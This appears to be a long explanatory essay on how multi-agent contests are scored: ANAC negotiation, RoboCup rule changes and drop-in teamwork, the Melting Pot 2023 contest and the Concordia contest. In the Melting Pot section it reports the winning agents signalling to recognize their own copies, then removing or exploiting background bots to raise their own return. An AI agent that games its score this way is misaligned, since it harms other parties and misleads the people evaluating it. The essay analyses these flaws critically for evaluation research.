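Winning across many conditions is better evidence of a robust strategy than winning repeatedly under one set of rules. But strategies that did badly in the first stage were eliminated before they could be tested in a faster-changing environment. The winner's score also depended on the other finalists, because copying works only if other individuals use behaviours worth copying.

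### Would the players switch strategy?

In the basic form of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010, two programs with private preferences exchange offers on several issues. Each scores between 0 and 1 depending on how well the agreement matches its preferences, and both get nothing if they don't agree by the deadline. According to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*, the incentive to win led more entrants each year to submit agents that adapted to their opponents, and agents that were too nice got exploited.

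In 2011, 18 teams entered, and each supplied a negotiation scenario. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) explains that this was meant to reduce bias from the organizers, though most teams supplied fairly small scenarios in which both sides could do well. Eight agents reached the final. The last column applies Copeland's method to the published averages, treating the eight final scenarios as voters and counting a tie as half a point.

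| Agent | Qualifying score (rank) | Final score (rank) | Copeland points in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.708 (2) | 0.749 (1) | 6.5 |
| Gahboninho | 0.756 (1) | 0.740 (2) | 5.5 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.701 (5) | 0.686 (3) | 4 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.706 (3) | 0.617 (8) | 4 |

HardHeaded wins whether agents are ranked by average score or by Copeland. ValueModelAgent is last on average but ties for third under Copeland, which doesn't reflect how badly it did in its two worst scenarios, where it scored 0.137 and 0.037. The average seems fairer here, because near-zero scores come mostly from failing to reach a deal.

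HardHeaded made the smallest concessions of any finalist to an opponent that steadily conceded. This strategy works only if others concede. Copies of HardHeaded averaged 0.576 against each other, while copies of Gahboninho averaged 0.713.

Baarslag and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if players could change agents. They imagined eight players who could each use any of the eight finalists, which allows 6,435 combinations. For each combination, they used the recorded scores to check whether any single player would gain significantly by switching agents. They then followed the most profitable switch to a new combination and repeated the check.

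These switches led from 37% of the combinations to a stable group of seven Gahboninhos and one agent called Nice Tit-For-Tat. The other 63% led to an endless cycle in which players using HardHeaded had the highest scores. Gahboninho was the more robust choice in this sense, although it had lost the final. It had also won the qualifying round, but that result is harder to compare with the final, because the finalists had two weeks to revise their agents and the final used fewer scenarios.

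The analysis makes results depend less on how many people happened to enter each kind of agent. It can't show how the finalists would do against a new agent, and it assumes that players know the scores and switch agents whenever switching would raise their own score.

Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, analysed ANAC's 2022 negotiation league, in which agents could learn from earlier meetings with the same opponent. In the official results, DreamTeam109Agent beat ChargingBoul by 0.7247 to 0.7238. The organizers later let another team fix its faulty agent and ran a larger tournament, in which ChargingBoul came first and DreamTeam109Agent third.

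Renting also calculated the results for all 524,268 groups of two or more that the 19 agents could form. Every agent came first in some groups, and ChargingBoul came first in about a third.

An agent called MiCRO came tenth in the full field. It doesn't learn or model its opponent, and makes its smallest possible concession each time the other side makes a new offer. Yet two copies of MiCRO averaged 0.820 against each other, and neither player could have done better by switching to any of the other 18 agents. ChargingBoul earned more than MiCRO overall because it did better against weak opponents. The better choice between the two depends on whether people would keep using those weak agents after seeing the results.

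Renting considered Elo, Nash averaging and voting for this league and found none of them convincing. Elo assumes that entrants don't beat each other in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Nash averaging is designed for zero-sum games, and voting ignores the size of the scores.

The 2022 league also gave separate prizes for an agent's own score and for the joint score of both sides. DreamTeam109Agent won both prizes. But in the larger rerun, AgentFish had the second-highest joint score and came 16th on its own score. It reached a deal in 99.7% of its negotiations, but its own score averaged 0.590 while its opponents averaged 0.911. A prize for the joint score can therefore reward an agent for giving in as well as for finding deals that suit both sides.

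## What has RoboCup gained from new rules and unfamiliar teammates?

A football team wins or loses together, so its players always share a score. RoboCup, first held in 1997, aims for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the reigning World Cup champions under FIFA rules by 2050. Universities and other organizations enter teams in separate leagues, compete at an annual world championship, and then improve their programs for the next one.

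In the Standard Platform League, every team programs the same small humanoid robot, the NAO, so the contest is mostly about software. In the 2D simulation league, eleven programs a side move discs around a flat virtual pitch, and researchers can replay a match thousands of times. Players in the 3D simulation league are simulated humanoids that have to walk and can fall over.

### Changing the game once teams master it

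Akiyama, who released one of the 2D league's main code bases, and two co-authors list that league's rule changes and the reasons for them in Akiyama, Dorer and Lau, *On the Progress of Soccer Simulation Leagues*. These are some of the main ones:

| Year | Change | Reason or intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Goalkeepers, offside and limited stamina | Closer to human football; teams must manage energy |
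| 1999 | A coach program that sees the whole pitch | Teams should adapt during a match |
| 2000 | Harder kicks | Faster, more attractive matches |
| 2002 | A tackle | Defenders could no longer stop good dribblers |
| 2008 | At least ten player types per team | Assigning roles becomes harder |
| 2009 | A cap on each player's stamina for the whole match | More careful planning of effort and substitutions |

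The organizers also left the simulator almost unchanged from 2003 to 2007 and again from 2010 to 2015. Akiyama and colleagues point out that when the rules change, researchers spend much of their time adapting to them.

The 3D league gave up much of its teamwork for realism. Its players were spheres until 2007, when the organizers replaced them with humanoids. The simulator couldn't handle more than four humanoids, so teams shrank from 11 players to two, and coordination mattered less that year than walking. Teams returned to 11 players in 2012. In 2013 the organizers added variations of the robot and published the exact models only days before the event, so teams needed methods that would work on any similar robot.

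New rules didn't necessarily produce new winners. UT Austin says its team, UT Austin Villa, won seven 3D titles in the eight years up to 2018.

An unannounced change is a stricter test. In 2001 the 2D league's organizers secretly halved the players' running speed on the upper half of the pitch. According to *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (Prokopenko, Wang and colleagues, 2017), the change was obvious to human spectators, but none of the programs could diagnose the problem.

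### What teams did with each other's programs

Simulation teams must release their compiled programs after each championship. Releasing source code is voluntary but has had more influence. In 2010 the Japanese team HELIOS published a major update of agent2d, a basic team with working low-level skills. Nearly 80% of the 2D league's teams switched to it over the next few years, according to Prokopenko and Wang's *Disruptive innovations in RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (2016). They compare agent2d to standard hardware that frees teams to work on tactics. Their own team, Gliders, won with it in 2016.

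The shared code, agent2d, made it easier to enter but apparently no easier to reach the top. In *Progress in RoboCup Revisited*, Gabel, Falkenberg and Godehardt replayed matches between each year's semi-finalists. The two strongest institutions took 68.1% of the points for 2010–2015, up from 49.8% for 2003–2007. One of them was WrightEagle, a Chinese team that didn't use agent2d.

Releasing programs also let teams overfit to them. Budden, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *RoboCup Simulation Leagues*, ranked each year's top eight teams by replaying about 1,000 matches per pair, then played each team against the standard agent2d team. In 2012, goal difference against agent2d correlated at 0.98 with the replayed ranking. The correlation fell to 0.55 in 2013 and 0.57 in 2014. They explain that teams had been tuning their play against agent2d, then switched to tuning it against the previous year's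 best programs.

Gliders' developers ran close to ten million trials to evolve different behaviour for each known opponent. During a match, the program switched parts of its code on or off according to the other team's name.

### Do newer champions beat older ones?

Gabel and colleagues ran more than 17,000 matches between the top four teams of every year from 2010 to 2015. The later teams took more points in every pairing of years, although the 2015 teams took only 50.3% of the points against those of 2014. Progress had slowed. Between 2003 and 2007, average goals scored rose by a factor of 3.27 and average goals conceded fell by a factor of 8.56. Between 2010 and 2014, the factors were 1.78 and 2.59.

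Prokopenko and colleagues then played the six champions of 2011 to 2016 against one another, 1,000 times per pair, and the final ranking matched the order of the years exactly. Some matchups were close, however. The 2014 and 2015 champions averaged 2.5 goals each when they met. The 2011 champion outscored the 2013 champion 3.2 to 2.9 on average, but the scoring method rounded this to a draw.

These matches probably overstate progress, because new teams can practise against an old champion's program, which was written without knowledge of their play. Gabel and colleagues looked for this overfitting. They reasoned that if teams were fitting their play to last year's leaders, an old program should start to recover once nobody was preparing for it. Instead, programs lost 10–20% of their strength per year. This makes extreme overfitting unlikely, but steady general improvement could hide a milder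 form. A better test would pit old and new champions against teams that had prepared for neither.

The replays also show how much luck affects a single championship. In the 2016 championship, the team Ri-one finished third and Oxsy fifth. In the replays, with about 4,000 matches per pair of teams, Oxsy came third and Ri-one sixth.

### Football with strangers

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* defines ad hoc teamwork as cooperating on the fly with other agents, without joint training or an agreed way of coordinating (the 2022 survey also credits RoboCup with providing a platform for it). In 2013 RoboCup introduced drop-in player challenges, in which organizers form teams from players that different groups programmed. MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues (2014), in *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*, describe the first ones:

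| League | Entrants | Games at the event | Each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Platform | 6 | 4 | Five robots |
| 2D simulation | 9 | 7 | Two players from each of three entrants, plus a standard goalkeeper |
| 3D simulation | 10 | 4 | Two players from each of five entrants |

Both simulation leagues scored an entrant by its average goal difference over all its games. Everyone on a side gets the same goal difference from a game, however much they contributed. But over enough different line-ups, the quality of teammates and opponents evens out, so the average reflects the entrant's own effect.

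The events had far too few games to rank the teams reliably. MacAlpine and colleagues later replayed the challenges with the released programs, playing every possible line-up five times, for a total of 4,200 games in 2D and 630 in 3D. The team that had finished last at the 2D event came third in the replays. In 3D, the winner fell to fourth and UT Austin Villa rose from a tie for seventh to second. The event rankings had Spearman correlations of only 0.58 (2D) and 0.54 (3D) with the replay rankings.

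Judging by the standard errors from the replays, a 2D entrant's goal difference varied by about 7.5 goals from game to game. Each entrant played four or five games at the event, so its average had a standard error of about 3.5 goals. The best average was +2.4 and the worst −2.8, so luck alone could have produced most of that spread.

The organizers of the 2014 3D challenge found that goal differences settled only after about half of all possible line-ups had played. With ten entrants and five on each side, that is 63 of 126 line-ups. With 15 entrants there are 378,378 line-ups, so playing half of them is impossible in practice.

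In *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine and Stone (2017) therefore predict the missing results. Their model has one number for each entrant's strength, one for how well each pair plays together and one for how each pair fares as opponents, which makes 100 numbers for ten entrants. They fitted it to half the games in two experiments. Compared with averaging those games, the model reduced the squared error in the final scores by 50% in one experiment and 70% in the other.

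### When the champion was the worst teammate

WrightEagle won the main 2D tournament in 2013 but came last in the drop-in replays, with an average goal difference of −6.2. The next-worst entrant averaged −3.4. MacAlpine and colleagues see a trend for better teams to also be better drop-in players, but they exclude WrightEagle from the calculation. Across all nine entrants, the Spearman correlation between drop-in rank and main rank is 0.02. Without WrightEagle it is 0.45, which is weak evidence with only eight teams. In 3D, the correlation is 0.58.

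Shared code may explain WrightEagle's result. Most 2D teams used agent2d, which includes standard formations for 11 players. The organizers reduced each side to seven so that these formations couldn't coordinate players who were meant to be strangers. But agent2d players could still have shared other behaviors that WrightEagle's independently written players lacked. Nobody tested this explanation. If it is right, the challenge partly measured compatibility with the most popular code, and a cooperation contest in which most entrants use the same language model could have the same problem.

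### Judging robots as teammates

Physical robots can't play thousands of games, so the Standard Platform League added human judges. Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*, report how drop-in ranks compared with ranks in the main tournament:

| Year | Games | Entrants ranked | Correlation with main rank |
|---|---|---|---|
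| 2013 | 4 | 6 | 0.73 |
| 2014 | 15 | 23 | 0.30 |
| 2015 | 19 | 27 | 0.36 |

The University of New South Wales team won the main competition in both 2014 and 2015 but came ninth in the drop-in competition each time. The figures for those two years don't support MacAlpine and Stone's statement that drop-in and main results have been highly correlated across these challenges.

Noise in the drop-in ranks could explain some of the low correlations, since each entrant had only six to eight scheduled games, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. Among the 20 teams that entered both years, the 2014 and 2015 drop-in ranks have a correlation of 0.47, even though the scoring changed in between. The German teams B-Human and HTWK took the top two places in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Wikipedia's *RoboCup Standard Platform League*. Both had practised at drop-in games in Germany before the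 2014 and 2015 championships, so experience with the format may have helped them as much as a general talent for teamwork.

Combining the judges' scores with the match results was difficult. In 2014 the organizers scaled each component so that the best entrant got 100 points and the worst got 0. One entrant's robot was inactive or missing for most of its games, and the judges gave it a very low score. That score set the bottom of the scale, which pushed 17 of the 23 entrants above 70 points and gave the judges less influence than intended. In 2015 the organizers excluded entrants with negative scores from the final ranking and doubled the weight of the judges' component.

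Entrants adapted to the judges too. In 2014 judges gave points for useful passes and took points off for pushing a teammate. Some teams that didn't trust their teammates' messages kept their robots at fixed positions, partly to avoid clashes that might lose them points. Others avoided playing in goal because they thought a goalkeeper had little chance to impress the judges. Teams became more willing to play in goal after the organizers revised the judging criteria.

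There were good reasons for the distrust. Robots could radio their own position and the ball's to teammates, but many couldn't work out their own position, and some consistently sent wrong information. B-Human's robots compared each teammate's reports of the ball with their own observations and relied only on teammates whose reports matched. In 2014 the organizers made the messages compulsory but didn't check that robots sent them, and not every team complied. The next year they used software to keep silent robots off the pitch.

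Each year the five best drop-in players also formed a team to play the main champion. In 2014 they lost 4–2, a respectable result against a team that had conceded one goal in seven matches. In 2015 they lost 5–0, with teammates often going for the ball at the same time. Genter and colleagues suggest that the players had been programmed for unreliable teammates and couldn't adjust to good ones. So the players who did best in mixed teams did not necessarily make the best team together.

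### Separating teamwork from skill

Goal difference can also reward players for ignoring their teammates. MacAlpine and colleagues tested a version of UT Austin Villa's 3D player that dribbled and never kicked the ball. Its average goal difference was 1.37, against 0.78 for the normal version. This was probably because UT Austin Villa's players were more skilful than most of their teammates, so a pass often gave the ball to a weaker player.

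MacAlpine and Stone try to remove the effect of skill. They first have every entrant play every other with full teams of its own players. From those results they calculate the goal difference an entrant should get in mixed teams:

expected score = (sum of its average winning margins over the other entrants) / (*K*(*N* − 1)),

where *N* is the number of entrants and *K* the number on each side. The teamwork score is the actual drop-in average minus this expected score.

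They checked the method on ten players they had built, two at each of five walking speeds. In each pair, the considerate version left the ball to a closer teammate, and the selfish version went for it anyway. The fastest player's winning margins added up to 8.22 goals, so its expected score was 8.22/45 = 0.18. In mixed teams, its considerate version scored 0.20 and its selfish version 0.11. Subtracting the expected score gives teamwork scores of +0.02 and −0.07.

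The fast selfish player ranked above three considerate but slower players on goal difference alone. The teamwork score ranked all five considerate players above all five selfish ones. But when the players' speeds differed more, slow players got teamwork scores that were too high. MacAlpine and Stone correct for this by adding reference players with the same teamwork but different speeds, and measuring the other players against them.

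The corrected method ranked UT Austin Villa first among the 2015 3D entrants. MacAlpine and Stone belong to that team and built the reference players, so an independent set of reference players would make the result more convincing. The method also has a bias that reference players don't remove. A team whose players coordinate very well with each other wins its full-team matches by more, and the formula counts that coordination as individual skill. It therefore predicts better results for those players when they join unfamiliar teammates.

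A skilled team can also do well in drop-in games. At RoboCup 2017, the German team NimbRo won both the main tournament and the drop-in games for teen-sized humanoids, according to *Advanced Soccer Skills and Team Play of RoboCup 2017 TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018).

### Does any of this help outside football?

Robohub's *What has twenty years of RoboCup taught us* (2017) credits decades of competitions with many of the advances behind autonomous vehicles. The best-documented successes are more modest. Budden and colleagues describe how researchers searched for good walking settings on a simulated NAO robot, where they could run many trials in parallel without wearing out a real one, and then fine-tuned the best settings on real NAOs. Walking is useful well beyond football, and the method could work for other robots, but this example only shows transfer from a simulator to the same model of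 robot, not to a warehouse or a hospital.

The evidence suggests that teams engineer for football, and even for particular opponents. Gliders' name-based switches are useless against a team it has never met, and no program coped with the half-speed pitch of 2001. Published research didn't transfer easily to the competition either. Genter and colleagues had expected entrants to apply published methods for ad hoc teamwork directly, but most of those methods relied on assumptions that failed with real, unknown robots. They propose that checking whether teammates are reliable would also help robots in search and rescue. This is plausible because wrong messages are a problem outside football too, but the competition didn't test it.

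### The price of new rules

In 2026 RoboCup merged the Standard Platform League and the Humanoid League into a new Humanoid Soccer League, with divisions for robots of different sizes and weights. B-Human has moved from the NAO robot to the Booster K1. Laue, a member of B-Human, writes that the team can keep many of its software components but will develop many others from scratch. The new league may bring RoboCup closer to its 2050 goal, but it interrupts a series of competitions that had used the NAO since 2008. If B-Human plays better in 2026 than in 2025, the improvement may come from the new robot.

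The same problem limits measurements of progress in the simulation leagues. Gabel and colleagues could compare teams from different years only within the two periods when the simulator stayed the same. They had no fair way to match the 2007 champions against the 2010 champions, because the game had changed in between.

The 2D league found an easy partial remedy in 2016, when each of the 18 teams played one match against the 2015 champion. Only the two eventual finalists beat it, and longer replays suggested that it would have finished third. This method, like rerunning old winners on a new ARC test, works only while the old program can still take part under the new rules.

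Organizers of a cooperation contest could also reuse a few secret scenarios each year and replace the rest. Only scores on the reused scenarios would be comparable across years.

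## Why did hand-written programs win the Melting Pot contest?

The Melting Pot contest of 2023 placed agents among strangers whose interests only partly matched their own, unlike RoboCup drop-in games, where teammates are strangers but share the goal of winning the match. MIT, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation organized it to promote cooperative intelligence, which the Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* defines as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and partners.

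More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part in the Melting Pot contest. Trivedi and colleagues had invited entries based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The winning team instead wrote a set of rules by hand for each game, including routines for telling copies of its own program from outsiders.

### Four games and the strangers in them

The contest used four substrates, all small two-dimensional worlds in which each player sees only its surroundings:

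| Substrate | Players | How a player earns reward | The temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Eating apples, which stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty | Eating while others clean |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Eating ripe berries, worth 2 in the player's favourite colour and 1 otherwise | Eating while others plant |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collecting tokens for cooperation or defection, then meeting another player | Defecting |
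| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claiming walls | Taking other players' rooms by force |

In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry's chance of ripening is proportional to the number of plants of its colour. The 348 plants start evenly divided among three colours, so replanting them all in one colour makes berries ripen three times as fast. Everyone gains from having a single colour, but half the players prefer red and half prefer green. Players can "zap" each other with a beam, and in Territory this can remove a player for the rest of the game.

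The organizers built the background bots. A designer decided how a bot should behave, trained it by rewarding particular events, and checked it in 10 to 30 games with other bots. For more complicated bots, a short script switched between trained behaviours. One bot in the game Clean Up, for example, cleaned only while others were cleaning. Some scenarios put the entrant's agents in the majority (resident mode) and others put them in the minority (visitor mode).

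An entry's score in a scenario depended only on the average reward of its own agents, the focal return. The organizers rescaled it so that the worst baseline program scored 0 and the best scored 1:

score = (entry's return − worst baseline's return) / (best baseline's return − worst baseline's return).

The baselines included a program that moved at random and "exploiters" that had trained on the test scenario itself. This was supposed to make a score of 1 hard to reach, but it didn't always. Agapiou and colleagues had reported that in one Clean Up scenario the exploiter did no better than random moves, and that only baselines trained to share rewards learned to play Clean Up significantly better than random.

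Weak baselines matter because the scale has no upper limit. An entry that earns 50 scores 4.0 if the baselines earn between 10 and 20, but 0.44 if they earn between 10 and 100. A program whose author simply knows that somebody has to clean the river could therefore score very high in a few scenarios and make up for poor results elsewhere.

### Practising on the final exam

Entrants competed in three phases. An episode is one complete game.

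| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During development, entrants had the bots' code and could submit two entries a day. During the ten-day practice phase, teams could keep adjusting their agents in response to their scores. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, told entrants that practice would use new scenarios from the same distribution as the final ones. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the 12 practice scenarios, three from each substrate, were actually part of the final 51, so teams had already received feedback on almost a quarter of the final test.

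Each team could enter up to three submissions in the final, and its rank depended on whichever scored best on the 51 scenarios. The winning team submitted one version of its Allelopathic Harvest rules that preferred red berries and another that preferred green, so it didn't have to commit to a colour before the final.

A team probably couldn't have gained much from either leak by luck alone. If a team picks the best of 20 equally good versions in practice, and each version's scenario scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, luck raises its final average by about 0.025. Choosing the best of three such versions on the final set adds about the same again. A team could gain more by deliberately tuning to the 12 scenarios or by building three versions on different guesses.

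The organizers could easily have avoided both leaks by using the 12 practice scenarios to choose each team's entry and the other 39 to rank the teams. The scores for individual scenarios are public, so anyone can still check how much the overlap mattered by recalculating the ranking on those 39.

### What the winning program did

*Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules of the winning team, Marlshmallows. In Territory, each agent begins by turning around and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. Any neighbour that doesn't do the same must be an outsider. When two agents meet later, they fire the beam once to identify themselves. Each agent has only eight others to greet, so a player that fires more than eight times must also be an outsider. The agents stay out of the outsiders' firing range, attack when they can safely, and from step 70 break through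 walls to claim more territory.

This is much like the password that Southampton's programs used in 2004. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* guarded against the older form of the trick by allowing one entry per team and letting the organizers disqualify teams whose entries were nearly identical. But copies of one entry played together, and the rules let entrants design agents however they liked, so the copies could legally favour one another.

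In Clean Up, the agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others go to eat apples. The cleaners leave to eat if they see no dirt for 20 steps, or if they see enough other players in the water. The original Melting Pot paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), recommends this kind of division of labour, in which agents choose their roles during the game in response to one another. In one public scenario, however, the bots clean constantly and rarely eat, so Agapiou and colleagues say that the visitors serve the whole group best by eating the apples.

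The winners' rules for the prisoner's dilemma are harder to defend as cooperation. The agents look for red tokens, which stand for defection according to another team's description in the appendix, and collect green ones only if they see no red. This tactic works well against the unconditional cooperators in two of the six public scenarios, but other bots stop cooperating after one, two or three defections. Of the eight entries that Trivedi and colleagues compared in detail, the winner was the weakest in this substrate.

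### Why rules beat learning

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the success of hand-written programs to how easily people could understand the games. Programmers could watch their agents play, find a mistake and fix the rule responsible. The maps stayed the same between development and the final because the contest tested how agents handled new partners. A rule such as "walk to the west wall" was therefore as reliable in the final as in development.

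Learning agents had to discover everything from images and rewards. A team called MeltingTeam explains that in Clean Up, no apples grow if no agent knows how to clean, so the agents never receive a reward that could teach them to clean. The team had to add artificial rewards for cleaning. Another team, rookie, combined learning with some fixed strategies. It wanted its agents to turn blue in Allelopathic Harvest so that they could recognize each other, but it had confused the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day.

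Several teams using reinforcement learning still beat the best baseline, but direct knowledge of the rules helped more when teams had four fixed games and about two and a half months. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that trained agents might have had the advantage in games with more complicated rules.

### Who paid for the high scores?

According to Trivedi and colleagues, some high-scoring teams left the bots badly off, and those with hand-written programs left them worst off. In one recorded Territory game, two focal agents kill the only outsider and then share the territory. In a Clean Up game, focal agents line up to recognize one another, then start cleaning so that the reciprocating bots join in. The focal agents then go off to eat apples while the bots keep cleaning.

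The contest's definition of cooperative intelligence combined achieving one's own goals with promoting social welfare, but the score measured only the first. The organizers relied on their choice of scenarios to account for social welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation said in its announcement that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to earn a high return. Trivedi and colleagues' own criterion was weaker. They chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. An agent might still do as well or better by harming others in such scenarios, and some agents found ways to do so.

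In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the top entries' advantage. The organizers had tagged each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven demands that tended to go with lower scores. For each entry, they estimated an ability between 0 and 1 for each demand, plus a "base chance". Their model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand, or the base chance if it doesn't.

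The winner had a base chance of 0.837 and a reciprocity ability of 0.416. One entry from another team had 0.806 and 0.834. Putting these estimates into the model gives the following predictions, on a scale where each score lies between 0 and 1:

| Scenario | Winner | Other entry |
|---|---|---|
| None of the seven demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The winner leads when the scenario makes none of these demands and clearly loses when it requires reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues found high base chances among the top entries, including some that had learned their behaviour. They conclude that the leaders probably owed much of their advantage to scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability.

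This analysis supports the suspicion about the ranking, but its labels overstate what it measures. The model infers "abilities" from focal returns, so an agent that exploits reciprocating bots well gets a high reciprocity score. It also doesn't account for differences between substrates. The winner's low reciprocity score may partly reflect its bad results in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the reason for them. Several members of the group had also worked on the contest report, so the analysis is not independent. The bots' own rewards are more direct evidence of harm.

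### A precise answer to a narrow question

The 95% confidence intervals of the leading teams barely overlapped. Trivedi and colleagues also recalculated the scores without the best quarter and the worst quarter of the episodes, so that a few unusual games couldn't decide the result. The teams' scores moved closer together, but their order stayed the same.

A full evaluation covered 4,080 games, with 80 episodes in each of 51 scenarios, so luck within games had little influence. The ranking was reliable for these scenarios but might not be for new ones. If one team leads another by 0.15 on average, and that lead varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the average over 51 randomly drawn scenarios is about 0.11. The better team on these 51 could therefore easily lose on another 51.

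A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and more testing doesn't make it valid. A thousand more scenarios of the same kind would reduce the error in the focal return, but focal return still wouldn't measure social welfare. If agents raise their return by removing outsiders, replaying the games only measures that gain more precisely. Discarding extreme episodes doesn't help either, because an agent that follows fixed rules does the same thing in its ordinary games.

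### Would the organizers' lessons have changed the winner?

One of the three lessons Trivedi and colleagues drew was that hand-written programs had overfitted to the focal return more than learned ones. Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between insiders and outsiders, and hadn't allowed for people writing programs that did. Banning hand-written rules would have changed the winner but wouldn't have removed the incentive to exploit that difference. MeltingTeam believed that the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the bots. Its agents couldn't use the images to tell the two groups apart, so it trained them to always cooperate. With a better method of recognition, a learned entry could exploit the same loophole.

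The organizers also wished they had ranked entries by their scores on each substrate, since the top two teams excelled on a few and did very badly on others. AIcrowd's scoring rules averaged the scenarios within each substrate and then averaged the four results. This gave the substrates equal weight, but it let a huge score on one make up for a failure on another. Suppose team A scores 2.4 on two substrates and 0.2 on the other two, while team B scores 1.2 on all four. A wins by 1.3 to 1.2. If A ranks first twice and last twice in a field of 12, its average rank is 6.5, and B beats it by coming third everywhere. Marlshmallows would probably have lost first place for the same reason if entries had been ranked by substrate, and almost certainly if they had been ranked by each team's worst substrate. But an entry could still have ranked well on all four substrates in ways that left the bots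 worse off.

The organizers concluded that the final scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones and should have been more varied. The effect on the winner would have depended on which scenarios were added. Tešić and colleagues estimate the winner's ability as a visitor at 0.97, against 0.50 to 0.75 for entries from seven other teams, so more visitor scenarios would probably have increased its lead. More scenarios that required reciprocity would have reduced it. The winner's system of signals treats every player that doesn't give the signal as an outsider, so new bots wouldn't defeat it unless they happened to copy the signal. A scenario with only one focal agent would be a better test, since that agent has no copies to favour. Bots that imitate their neighbours would also be useful.

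The remaining lesson was to use several measures of social welfare. Agapiou and colleagues had proposed the bots' average reward as a second measure in 2022, before the contest. A simplified version of the Territory game shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose two focal agents and one outsider could each earn 100 points by sharing the space, or the two focal agents could remove the outsider and split its 100 points.

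| Measure | All three share | The two remove the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Average focal return | 100 | 150 |
| Total reward of all players | 300 | 300 |
| Outsider's reward | 100 | 0 |
| Lowest reward of any player | 100 | 0 |

Trivedi and colleagues measured social welfare by the total, for simplicity. Adding the total to the score wouldn't have penalized the killing in this example, but adding the outsider's reward would have. Using the outsider's reward has drawbacks too. Two of the four public Territory scenarios featured aggressive bots, and an agent can raise an aggressor's reward by giving up its own territory. Bots that always clean the river will also earn little whichever agents visit them. A fairer measure would compare the bots' rewards with what the same bots earn alongside a standard set of agents, and would leave out bots that attack first.

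If such a measure had carried enough weight, the submitted version of the winning program would probably have lost, because hand-written entries treated the bots so badly. But its developers would have written different rules for a different score. A program that identifies outsiders in order to attack them could just as easily use that ability to leave them alone, so Marlshmallows might still have won with agents that behaved better.

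## Did the Concordia Contest find agents that cooperate with strangers?

The winning Melting Pot team wrote its rules for four maps that stayed the same until the final. A year later, many of the same organizers moved the contest into text, where an agent has to talk to its partners and has no fixed map to write rules for. CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from a research centre at MIT, called for agents that could play people who need to cooperate "in groups that also contain strangers".

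The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. Some of their agents did better with strangers than a simple baseline, but only about five were clearly better. The agent that ranked first when the organizers supplied the strangers ranked last by Elo when the strangers were the other finalists.

### Role-playing with a language model as referee

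Concordia, open-source software from Google DeepMind, works much like a tabletop role-playing game. A language model acts as the game master, who describes the world and decides what happens in it. Each turn has three steps:

1. The game master tells each character, in writing, what that character sees and hears.
2. The agent playing the character writes what it wants to say or do.
3. The game master decides what comes of it and continues the story.

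Another component based on a language model turns the outcome into points. Entrants don't know the characters' memories, personality traits or social positions in advance, so they can't tailor an agent to a particular character.

The contest used five substrates:

| Substrate | What the players do | The conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then choose moves in small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Keeping a promise or profiting from breaking it |
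| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub to visit with friends, though some pubs close without warning | One's favourite pub or company |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | A better price or a sure deal |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike | Higher wages for all or today's pay |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | The other village's terms or one's own villagers' demands |

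Every entry ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, which was small even in 2024. Entrants supplied only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and decide what to ask the model. The organizers also limited how often an agent could call the model at each step. These rules kept richer teams from buying a better model, so the ranking compared the entrants' code.

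Development ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024, and teams could submit one agent a day for scoring. The organizers then tested the final entries in both resident and visitor mode on 14 held-out scenarios, with partners that entrants hadn't seen. These scenarios changed the time, place, number of players and partners but used the same five substrates, so the kinds of conflict were familiar. The best entries then played one another.

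### Two ways to score cooperation

Smith and colleagues define an agent's theoretical score as the share of players in a scenario who jointly follow strategies that the organizers class as cooperative. The actual contest based each agent's score on its own return. The Cooperative AI Foundation told entrants on the official contest page, *Concordia Contest 2024*, that average returns would decide the ranking.

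The two scores agree only if cooperation is also the most profitable choice. Smith and colleagues designed the scenarios with this in mind. They report that defecting "typically" lowered both social welfare and the defector's own result, but the exceptions depend on small details.

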